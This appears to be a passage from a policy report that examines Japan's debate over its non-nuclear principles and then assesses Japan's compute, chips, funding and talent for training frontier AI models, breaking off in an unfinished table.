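Port calls are easier to justify on grounds of convenience than of deterrence. A submarine in port reveals its position and gives an enemy another reason to attack the base. Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, believes Japan can strengthen deterrence without changing the rule and wants the issue left out of the new documents, according to The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026).

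The law is a smaller obstacle than public opinion, since a cabinet can change the third principle by itself. Officially, the principles stand and Takaichi's cabinet follows Okada's statement, which leaves room for an exception in an emergency. But that exception would not solve the problem of the new missile, because attack submarines mostly visit Japan in peacetime. To allow those visits openly, Japan would need the 2.5 principles. Otherwise it would have to turn back nuclear-armed submarines or go back to not asking what they carried.

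### Stationing and sharing

Stationing means keeping American nuclear weapons on Japanese soil permanently, as the United States did in Okinawa until 1972. Under sharing, Japan would also help plan their use and probably help deliver them. Some supporters want Japan's F-35A fighters modified to carry American nuclear bombs.

Support for nuclear sharing comes mainly from the Japan Innovation Party. In a Mainichi survey of 1,285 candidates before the February election, 91 per cent of the party's candidates wanted Japan to consider it, according to *LDP and JIP Differ on Nuclear Sharing* (2026). Some lawmakers at an LDP meeting on 11 November also asked to have the idea examined, Kyodo News reported. Supporters argue that Washington would find it harder to withhold weapons already in Japan during a crisis, and that sharing would give Tokyo a say in decisions it now leaves to the Americans.

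The second of these claims is overstated. Japan could gain more influence over planning, but if it followed NATO's model, the American president would still decide whether to use the weapons. Bombs at a few known air bases would also be vulnerable to Chinese or North Korean missiles early in a war. *Talking Points*, an interview from the US-Asia Law Institute (USALI), presents an alternative in which Japan would improve its conventional forces and early warning instead of seeking nuclear weapons or sharing.

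Nuclear sharing faces larger legal obstacles than port calls do. The NPT bars Japan from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO members say their sharing arrangement complies because the bombs stay under American control in peacetime, and the arrangement is older than the treaty. A Japanese arrangement would be new, and other governments would probably challenge it. Takaichi's government still rejects sharing.

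### Nuclear-powered submarines

A nuclear-powered submarine is driven by a reactor and need not carry nuclear weapons. Japan's submarines run on diesel engines and batteries. A nuclear-powered boat could stay underwater for months and travel fast over long distances, which would help Japan patrol the Pacific or follow Chinese submarines. Japanese supporters of nuclear-powered submarines gained another argument in October 2025, when Trump approved a South Korean plan for them.

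The Japan Innovation Party wants Japan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines soon. The LDP's June proposal did not include them, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site relaying the Sankei Shimbun. On 1 December, LDP members were still divided: some wanted to acquire the submarines, some wanted only a study, and others were opposed. The panel's draft calls for considering whether Japan could find enough crew and keep the reactors safe. The government has not decided whether to acquire the submarines and is considering whether to start a formal study.

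The three principles cover only weapons, so they do not rule out nuclear-powered naval vessels, but the peaceful-purposes rule in the Atomic Energy Basic Act may. Since the 1960s, Japanese governments have said that naval vessels could use nuclear propulsion only once it had become common in ordinary ships, which has not happened. To operate such vessels, Japan would have to change that interpretation or amend the Act. Its 1988 nuclear agreement with the United States forbids military use, so Japan would also need fuel from outside that agreement or a new agreement that allowed such use.

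Nuclear submarines would also complicate the inspections that make Japan's latent capability less alarming. Under its safeguards agreement, a state can arrange with the IAEA to exempt nuclear material from normal inspection while that material fuels a warship. Japan has never done this. The exemption would be lawful, but Japan could no longer say its nuclear programme was entirely civilian and fully inspected.

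### A Japanese bomb

Open support for a Japanese bomb remains rare. The official's remark in December 2025 drew attention because of his job, and there is no sign that the government followed it up. The arguments for a bomb are still that China is stronger and the United States less dependable. The obstacles are also familiar, and range from the NPT to the danger of attack before the bomb was ready. Takaichi has ruled out building one and said in Nagasaki that Japan would faithfully meet its obligations under the NPT.

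Albessard interprets the debates since 2022 mainly as attempts to strengthen the alliance and extended deterrence, and sees little real interest in a Japanese bomb. This interpretation fits three of the proposals quite well. Port calls and nuclear sharing would increase Japan's dependence on American weapons, and nuclear-powered submarines could support American operations in the Pacific. But a government might also want such submarines in case the United States withdrew.

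### What the public thinks

Polls show strong opposition to a Japanese bomb and less agreement about the third principle. Jiji Press asked about the official's remark soon after he made it (*60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In August, Kyodo News published a larger survey by the Japan Association for Public Opinion Research, which aimed to reach 3,000 people. The Ryukyu Shimpo reported that survey's result on sharing. The broadcaster NHK questioned 1,205 people by telephone.

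| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiji Press, January 2026 | The official's view that Japan should have nuclear weapons | 16.7% agreed, 62.6% disagreed, 20.7% were unsure |
| Japan Association for Public Opinion Research, June and July 2026 | Upholding the three principles | 76% in favour |
| The same survey | Nuclear sharing, with American weapons in Japan | 77% against |
| NHK, reported 11 August 2026 | Defending the three principles | 59% in favour, 33% against, 8% gave no clear view |
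| Newspaper poll cited by Albessard | Keeping the principles or revising non-introduction | 46% for keeping them, 39% for revising |

Albessard dates the last poll to 2023, but the headline he cites is about a Diet answer on Taiwan, so the poll was probably taken after Takaichi's answer in November 2025. That poll is the only one in the table that offered a choice about the third principle alone, and it found the narrowest margin. Many people who support the principles in general may therefore accept an exception for port calls. None of these polls asked about the emergency exception that the government is now considering.

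Even among Takaichi's supporters, most oppose Japan having nuclear weapons. In the Jiji poll, 57.6 per cent of those who backed her cabinet disagreed with the official. People also seem more comfortable with American protection than with the nuclear retaliation it could involve. In a survey discussed in the USALI interview, only 19 per cent thought the United States should retaliate with nuclear weapons if Japan were attacked.

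### Objections from survivors and China

Survivors of the atomic bombings object to any exception. A 90-year-old survivor told the Nagasaki broadcaster that an exception gains strength once a government creates it. He wanted Japan to put its effort into diplomacy that would prevent such an emergency. In December 2025 a network of survivors and civic groups asked the foreign and defence ministries to reaffirm the principles, and the Hiroshima Prefectural Assembly unanimously expressed concern about a review. By the end of January 2026, 282 local governments had adopted resolutions urging Japan to keep the principles, according to Japan Press Weekly's *282 municipalities call for Japan's adherence to 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026).

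Kawasaki also objects to the procedure, arguing in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道* (2026) that a cabinet should not change a policy the Diet has repeatedly endorsed unless the Diet debates it first. The current Diet session is due to end on 12 December, and the cabinet is expected to adopt the documents after that. The cabinet is legally free to do this, but Kawasaki has a good case that the Diet should at least debate a change first.

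China treats the whole revision as rearmament. China Military's *The expansionist essence of Japan's revision of the 'Three Security Documents'* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's accusation that Japan is trying to "chip away" at limits set by its constitution, its laws and international law. On the state broadcaster CCTV (2026), a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described the proposed submarine study as part of a push for nuclear weapons and accused Washington of using Japan as a pawn. This argument ignores the difference between a reactor and a warhead, as well as China's own growing arsenal and nuclear-powered submarines.

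## What could Japan draw on to build frontier AI?

Japan could probably train a model somewhat behind the frontier with the machines it already has. It has the money, the electricity and engineers who have built language models from scratch, but it would depend on American chips. Nvidia designed nearly all of Japan's accelerators (the specialised chips used for training), and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In July 2026 the Japanese government announced a much larger computing centre, intended mainly for AI that controls robots and factories.

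### How much computation a frontier model takes

The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

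That figure covers all of training, including the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports this clarification and quotes Kaplan's remark that many models used "considerably less". The figure applies to "most" models, however, not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more, and he took 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0.

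A Japanese project that aimed to match the best models would therefore need to plan for several times 10^26 operations. It would also need computation for experiments, since developers test many methods before a full training run. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The machines already in Japan

The best-known public machine is ABCI 3.0, which the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology opened near Tokyo in January 2025. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 accelerators, each with a theoretical speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. Actual speeds are lower because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of the theoretical speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40 per cent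 is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project.

The time needed for a training run is the total number of operations divided by the useful speed of the cluster:

10^26 ÷ (6,128 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 480 days.

SoftBank Corp., a Japanese telecommunications company, had installed over 10,000 Nvidia accelerators by July 2025, including about 4,000 of the Blackwell generation that followed the H200. The company reported their combined speed as 13.7 × 10^18 operations a second. This is the largest well-documented collection in the country, though SoftBank may have added to it since.

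| Machine | Accelerators | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200 | 480 | 1,430 |
| SoftBank's Blackwell chips | About 4,000 | 320 | 960 |
| All of SoftBank's accelerators | Over 10,000, of several generations | 210 | 630 |
| Noetra's planned centre (2028) | 27,500 Rubin | 26 | 79 |

The estimated training times for existing machines are optimistic. ABCI 3.0 serves many universities and companies, which would all lose access if one project used the whole machine for sixteen months. SoftBank rents out computing power and also uses it for its own models. Its older chips are much slower than its Blackwells, so it would be hard to train one model on all of them together. A run of a year or more would also occupy the machines while other laboratories improve their methods.

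On Kaplan's figures, a determined government could still use machines already in Japan to carry out a training run as large as those behind many of this year's Claude models, in between seven and sixteen months. If frontier models had needed 10^27 operations, ABCI 3.0 would have taken thirteen years to train one.

Other public machines add to the total, but not enough to change the overall assessment much. NVIDIA (2025) announced two computers with a combined 2,140 Blackwell accelerators for RIKEN, the national research institute. Together they are nearly as fast as ABCI 3.0. RIKEN intends them for science and quantum computing. It is also planning FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer due around 2030, with processors from Japan's Fujitsu and accelerators from NVIDIA.

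In 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promised grants to companies that rent out AI computing, including SoftBank, KDDI and Sakura Internet. The grants put more accelerators in Japan, but spread them across several data centres. A frontier training run works best on one large cluster with very fast connections, so a single project could effectively use only part of the national total.

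### Noetra's computing centre

The government's answer is Noetra, a company launched on 16 July 2026 to develop a Japanese foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) lists 44 companies among its investors and places its computing centre in Sakai, Osaka Prefecture. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* names SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda as Noetra's owners.

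The centre will have 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, reports 382 racks, which matches that total at 72 accelerators a rack. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the centre should open in June 2028 and draw about 140 megawatts.

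Each Rubin can perform roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, the centre would complete 10^26 operations in about 26 days. Nesov notes that Rubin is about 4.4 times faster at 8-bit precision. Developers who could train reliably at that precision might need only about a week, though utilisation would probably be lower.

Noetra would therefore put a serious frontier project within Japan's reach, though Japan would still have much less computing power than the largest American companies. Microsoft, for example, plans data centres with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Frontier training runs may also be much larger by 2028. Nesov guesses that a model Anthropic has postponed to 2027 might take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations to train, which would occupy Noetra's centre for about thirteen months.

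Electricity is a smaller obstacle. A 140-megawatt data centre needs about a sixth of the output of one reactor at the Takahama nuclear power station. Japan could supply several such centres, although connecting each one to the local grid takes time. At the July launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Japan would need far more data centres and stronger power grids for AI. Nvidia sells equipment for those data centres, but his point about grids is sound.

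The funding is less certain than the specification. The government has offered up to 1 trillion yen over five years. It has allocated 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, and the rest depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*). The Next Web notes that nobody has announced the computing centre's cost, so it is hard to say how much will remain for researchers and experiments.

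Noetra also plans to release its first model by March 2027, more than a year before the centre opens, so it will have to train the model on rented machines or those of its member companies. The model should give outsiders the first good evidence of what the combined team can do.

### Could Rapidus replace the imported chips?

Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, wants to manufacture some of the world's most advanced chips at Chitose, in Hokkaido. Its process belongs to the "2-nanometre" generation, a trade name that no longer corresponds to any length on the chip. Each transistor's gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage. Rapidus has made working transistors of this type, using a process developed with the American company IBM, and has run a pilot line since April 2025.

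Making a processor is harder. Reports in November 2026 said Rapidus had not yet produced working static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into almost every processor. Engineers use SRAM as an early test of a new process because it packs many tiny, nearly identical circuits together, and small manufacturing faults stop them from working. AiSeek's summary of the reports, *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026), says Rapidus needed to finish this work by the summer to stay on schedule. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also thought the setback put the production target at risk.

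The reports relied on unnamed people. Rapidus declined to discuss details of its research but told EconoTimes that it was still aiming to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028 (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). It has not published a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) for a complete processor, and it cannot have a useful one to publish if it has no working SRAM.

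Three weeks later, the plan for AI chips slipped. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, relays a Nikkei Asia report of 3 December that Rapidus had put off full production of its faster chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later. It had meant to produce these alongside standard chips from the start, but would now begin with only the standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots. Rapidus needs more time for the high-performance design kit, the set of rules and models that customers use to design chips for its process. A company executive attributed the change to growing demands from customers.

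Rapidus does not yet appear to have a customer for large volumes. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) counted 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to large volumes. Chip designers are reluctant to rely on a factory without a record of good yields, and the factory needs large orders to improve its yields and cover its costs. The government has so far made up for the missing revenue, with accumulated research and development support of about $15 billion, according to a Reuters figure cited by AiSeek.

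Shareholders have put in much less, and some of their money is public too. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's funding at 424.95 billion yen, or about $2.7 billion, after the latest contribution by the government's Information-Technology Promotion Agency. That round provided about a third of the total.

If Rapidus achieves good yields, wafer supply would not be the main obstacle to a national AI cluster. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips that current machines can print. If half of those chips worked and each accelerator needed two, one wafer would yield 15 accelerators. About 1,800 wafers would then equip a centre with as many accelerators as Noetra's, and a full-sized factory processes that many within weeks.

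The other parts would be harder to obtain. An accelerator needs stacks of very fast memory, and most of the supply comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, a US company with a factory in Hiroshima. Factories must then join the memory to the processor, a difficult step called packaging. Japan would also need competitive designs and software. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, designs its own accelerators, but most developers write their training programs for Nvidia's.

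Rapidus is unlikely to supply AI accelerators in volume before 2029. Even after that, its factory in Japan would depend on IBM's process and on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

### Materials and tools

Japan is much stronger further up the supply chain. Its companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a factory print circuits on silicon. Tokyo Electron builds nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist for the most advanced lithography. Lasertec, also Japanese, dominates the market for machines that inspect the masks carrying the circuit patterns.

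The government has some control over this industry. A state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main photoresist makers, in 2024. In 2019, Japan put pressure on South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour by tightening controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials. South Korean manufacturers responded by looking for other suppliers, so using this kind of leverage can weaken it.

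These products give Japan bargaining power, because TSMC and its rivals would struggle to make advanced chips without them. An American government that wanted to cut Japan off from Nvidia's accelerators would have to consider that Japan could withhold these products in response, which would also hurt Nvidia. The products would not, however, help Japan train a model if it did lose access to accelerators.

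### SoftBank's money

SoftBank Group, the investment company that controls SoftBank Corp., is the largest Japanese source of capital for AI. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) puts its total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13 per cent. This investment is around ten times the maximum amount the Japanese government has offered Noetra.

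Most of the money has gone abroad. OpenAI is American, and in January 2025 SoftBank joined it and other partners in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. SoftBank also owns nearly 90 per cent of Arm, which designs the processor architecture used in most phones and in Nvidia's newest server processors. Arm would be valuable to a Japanese chip programme, but it is based in Britain, and most of its customers and engineers are outside Japan.

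SoftBank has borrowed heavily to make these investments. It completed its latest $30 billion investment in OpenAI in three equal payments, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). It funded the earlier payments with a short-term loan, which it has repaid, and the last, on 1 October, with foreign-currency bonds it had sold in September. That month it also arranged a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

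The investments have also become riskier. SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen between July and September, after a profit of 2.5 trillion yen in the same months of 2025 (Kageyama, 2026, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*). It lost 768 billion yen over the half-year from April. *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (日本時事新聞, 2026) attributes 597.2 billion yen of losses to a review of power-generating equipment in the United States. On 20 November, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58 per cent during a wider fall in technology shares.

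In peacetime, the Japanese government has no obvious power to make a private company sell its foreign shares and spend the proceeds in Japan. An emergency law might give it that power, but SoftBank would then have to sell a very large stake quickly, perhaps in a falling market, and repay much of what it had borrowed. The US government would take an interest in who bought the shares. A 13 per cent stake also does not give SoftBank, let alone the Japanese government, a right to OpenAI's models or training methods.

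The government can influence future spending more easily. With Noetra, it offered public money to a group led by SoftBank Corp. and obtained a commitment to build in Japan. This approach is slower than seizing assets but much less damaging, and the state can afford it. The reported support for Rapidus and the maximum for Noetra total about $21 billion. Japan therefore does not need SoftBank's foreign investments to pay for a first frontier run, although it might need private capital on that scale to keep up with American companies for several years.

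### Models and people

Several Japanese organisations can train a large language model from scratch. SoftBank has the Sarashina models, Preferred Networks has PLaMo, and NEC has cotomi. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, leads an open project that publishes its models and much of their training data. METI's GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, has helped companies and universities pay for computation and share what they learn.

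These groups have worked on a much smaller scale than the leading American and Chinese ones. In 2024 NII trained a model with 172 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. It used about 2.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule estimates the operations in a training run as six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (1.72 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24.

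This is about one forty-sixth of 10^26. NII reported that the finished model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was then two years old. Preferred Networks reported the same year that its PLaMo model had outscored the stronger GPT-4 on a Japanese-language benchmark. A good result in Japanese is useful to Japanese customers, but it is weak evidence of frontier ability in programming, mathematics or scientific research. Japanese developers have improved their models since then, but none has released one that competes with the best American or Chinese systems across a broad range of tasks.

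Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded in 2023 by former Google researchers, is best known for combining existing models and automating parts of scientific research. Both can produce good work without a huge training run. Its staff would be valuable to a national project, but its record does not show that they could manage a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators.

Noetra should bring some of this expertise together. It will draw engineers from SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC and Fujitsu. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, led the development of SoftBank's language model, and he describes the company as a way to unite fragmented Japanese efforts and offer an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Noetra also plans research with 13 institutions, including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

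TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* (2026) reports that the computing centre will be able to train models with a trillion parameters. Noetra could train such a model and still be far from the frontier, because many large models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the run would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 per cent of 10^26.

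Training methods matter at least as much as size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Kaplan used the comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add without any improvement in the first stage of training. OpenAI's o3 likewise scored 149 on that index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

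Kaplan's disclosure is therefore less encouraging for Japan than the calculation of days suggests. Anthropic needed fewer than 10^26 operations because of algorithmic progress, much of which it keeps secret. A Japanese team with the same number of operations would probably produce a weaker model until it had discovered or copied comparable methods. To do that, it would need experienced researchers and a lot of computation for experiments, and Japanese laboratories have had little opportunity to run them on that scale.

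Japan could shorten the work by starting from a foreign model whose developers have published its weights, the trained values of its parameters. Some Japanese companies already adapt such models. Once downloaded, the weights remain usable even if relations with the developer's country deteriorate. But engineers learn less about training a new model by adapting a finished one than by training their own, and the best published models are not always as good as private ones.

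Data are a smaller problem. Since 2018 Japanese copyright law has allowed developers to analyse protected works for machine learning, with some exceptions. Japan's manufacturers also hold detailed records of how machines and skilled workers perform industrial tasks. Those records could give Noetra an advantage in robotics, though they would help less with a general model.

### Which of these assets Japan controls

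| Input | What Japan controls | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Those already installed in Japan | Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and foreign memory |
| Advanced chipmaking | The Rapidus pilot line | IBM's process and ASML's machines |
| Materials and tools | Leading producers of photoresist, wafers and equipment | Customers abroad |
| Electricity | Power stations and the grid | Imported fuel |
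| Public money | Funding for Rapidus, Noetra and research | Little, apart from the willingness of lenders and taxpayers |
| SoftBank's capital | Some influence over investment at home | OpenAI's value, foreign markets and SoftBank's creditors |
| Models and people | Several teams that can train from scratch | The best methods, which foreign companies hold |

Japan's weakest point is its supply of accelerators. The United States treats Japan as a close ally and lets it buy Nvidia's chips much more freely than China can. But the United States could tighten its export rules, and Japan has no domestic replacement for these chips. An embargo before June 2028 could stop Noetra's centre from opening with the chips it ordered.

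An embargo after the chips arrived would do less immediate harm. Japan could keep training models on them, although machines would gradually break down and Japan might lose access to Nvidia's repairs and software updates. American control looks weaker in this respect for chips than for nuclear fuel, because Washington keeps consent rights over the fuel long after delivery, while an ordinary sale of chips gives it no comparable right to approve what a Japanese company trains on them.

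## Would latent AI capacity decay faster than latent nuclear capacity?

Latent AI capacity would decay much faster than latent nuclear capacity if Japan wanted to be able to match the world's best models. A machine that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 480 days at the end of 2026 might need about three years, or more than twenty, to train a model that matched the frontier at the end of 2028. But the same machine would come closer every year to a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less computation.

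### Plutonium lasts, but skills fade

Plutonium-239, the most important isotope for weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission lowered an earlier estimate of Japan's plutonium stockpile, about 44.5 tonnes, by about 0.05 tonnes, or roughly one part in 900, to account for radioactive decay. Most of that loss was plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years. Plutonium-239 accounts for less than 1 kg of the loss each year. The Cabinet Office recorded decay losses of only 2.3 kg during 2025 in Japan's own reprocessing and fuel plants, which hold 7.7 tonnes.

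Plutonium-241 decays into americium, which makes old plutonium more radioactive to handle and worse as reactor fuel. Chemists can remove the americium, so the decay would complicate building a bomb but not prevent it.

Skills are less durable. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that bomb-making depends partly on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Their main evidence is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.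 Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

Part of the Soviet delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, a problem Japan would not have. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found nothing to rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is stronger for sophisticated weapons. Designers at the American laboratories use computer programs of up to a million lines, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found only a few dozen fully experienced designers even there, and these designers insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement.

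Some supporters of disarmament want bomb-making skills to disappear. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make it hard for a former nuclear power to rearm. Japan has never had bomb designers, so it has none of these skills to lose and would have to learn them whenever it decided to build a bomb. It could still lose its experience of reprocessing, handling plutonium and running reactors.

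Some of that experience is already fading. Monju has closed, engineers are decommissioning the Tokai plant, and Joyo, the country's only experimental fast reactor, has been idle since 2007. Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reports that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which operates Joyo, delayed the restart for a second time in April 2026, after regulators demanded more geological data. The agency still has about 3,200 employees at ten facilities, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

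The best figures on lost experience come from the power stations. About ten years after the Fukushima disaster, Kyodo News found that 460 of 1,923 employees at 15 stations had never worked at a running plant (Japan Today, *Nuclear reactor suspensions produce inexperienced plant workers*). The share has probably fallen since, because Japan had restarted 15 reactors by 2026 (Nippon.com, *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026).

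Utilities can rebuild these skills, though slowly. Before restarting its Onagawa reactor in 2024, Tohoku Electric trained new staff on simulators, sent them to conventional power stations and paired them with experienced operators. The company still told Energy Connects, in *Japan's Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers*, that experience at a working reactor was "incredibly important". Utilities have also lent about 120 staff to the Rokkasho project, JAIF reports. Japan's nuclear skills therefore seem to fade over a decade or more, and they can be restored.

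### Chips age and teams disperse

An AI programme has nothing as durable as plutonium. Large American cloud companies have generally assumed in their accounts that servers last five or six years. That figure allows for chips becoming outdated as well as breaking down, and there is little public evidence on how long accelerators physically last.

Faults begin much sooner. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The accelerators or their memory caused more than half of them. Technicians can fix many such faults if they have spare parts. If Japan stopped buying parts and lost, say, 10 per cent of its accelerators each year, it would have 81 per cent left after two years.

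The engineers would be harder to keep. They learn by practice how to keep a training run going through hundreds of faults, and how to choose settings for a model that costs too much to train twice. Nobody has measured how quickly a team loses these skills, partly because the leading companies have not stopped training. If Japan gave up large training runs, its best engineers would have a strong reason to move to a company that still conducted them.

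Japanese teams could practise on smaller models, much as Tohoku Electric used simulators, but some of the most useful methods need large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, "mixture of experts", the usual design for sparse models, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A team limited to small runs might wrongly conclude that such a method was hardly worth using.

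### How quickly the methods improve

Even a team that forgot nothing would fall behind, because other developers would keep improving their methods. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed for a given result falls each year.

An early estimate appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper found that by 2019 developers could match the 2012 accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, with one forty-fourth of the computation. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

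More recent estimates for general models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from additional computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

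The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The yearly improvement is fourfold based on one generation of Llama models and twentyfold based on another, and the full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best methods, whether or not these were the most capable, their central estimate was ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation other developers needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI.) A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depended mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient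 methods. That is a good reason to prefer six as a central value, though MIRI's figure may better describe how quickly the computation needed to reproduce a wasteful model falls.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models supports the general picture but gives no yearly rate. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that the company did not explain which new methods each Claude model used or how much each method contributed.

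### One machine, two targets

If training a model to a given capability takes C operations with today's methods, and a machine performs R useful operations a year, the training run takes C/R years. A run of 10^26 operations would take 480 days on ABCI 3.0, the public supercomputer near Tokyo.

Now suppose that Japan keeps the machine running but never expands it. If methods improve by a factor of a each year and the Japanese team learns them, the time needed for the same capability after t years is:

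C / (R × a^t)

With a = 6 and t = 2, the time falls from 480 days to 480/36, or about 13 days.

The frontier, however, moves. If the computation behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, a team that has learned all the new methods would need this long to match them:

C × g^t / R

If the team still uses the old methods, it also has to make up for every improvement it missed:

C × (g × a)^t / R

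The right value for g is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 coming from better methods. At their value of k, the rest implies that training computation grew about 4.5-fold a year. Spending on computing has grown at a similar rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. He puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. But this money also pays for serving customers and running experiments.

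Kaplan's figures suggest slower growth in the training runs themselves. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If a frontier model took 10^26 in 2026, growth averaged about 1.7 times a year. If it took 3 × 10^26, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Fable 5.0, growth averaged about 2.5 times a year. Annual growth factors of 1.5 and 4 therefore span most of the plausible range.

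| What the unexpanded machine has to match after two years | If g = 1.5 | If g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
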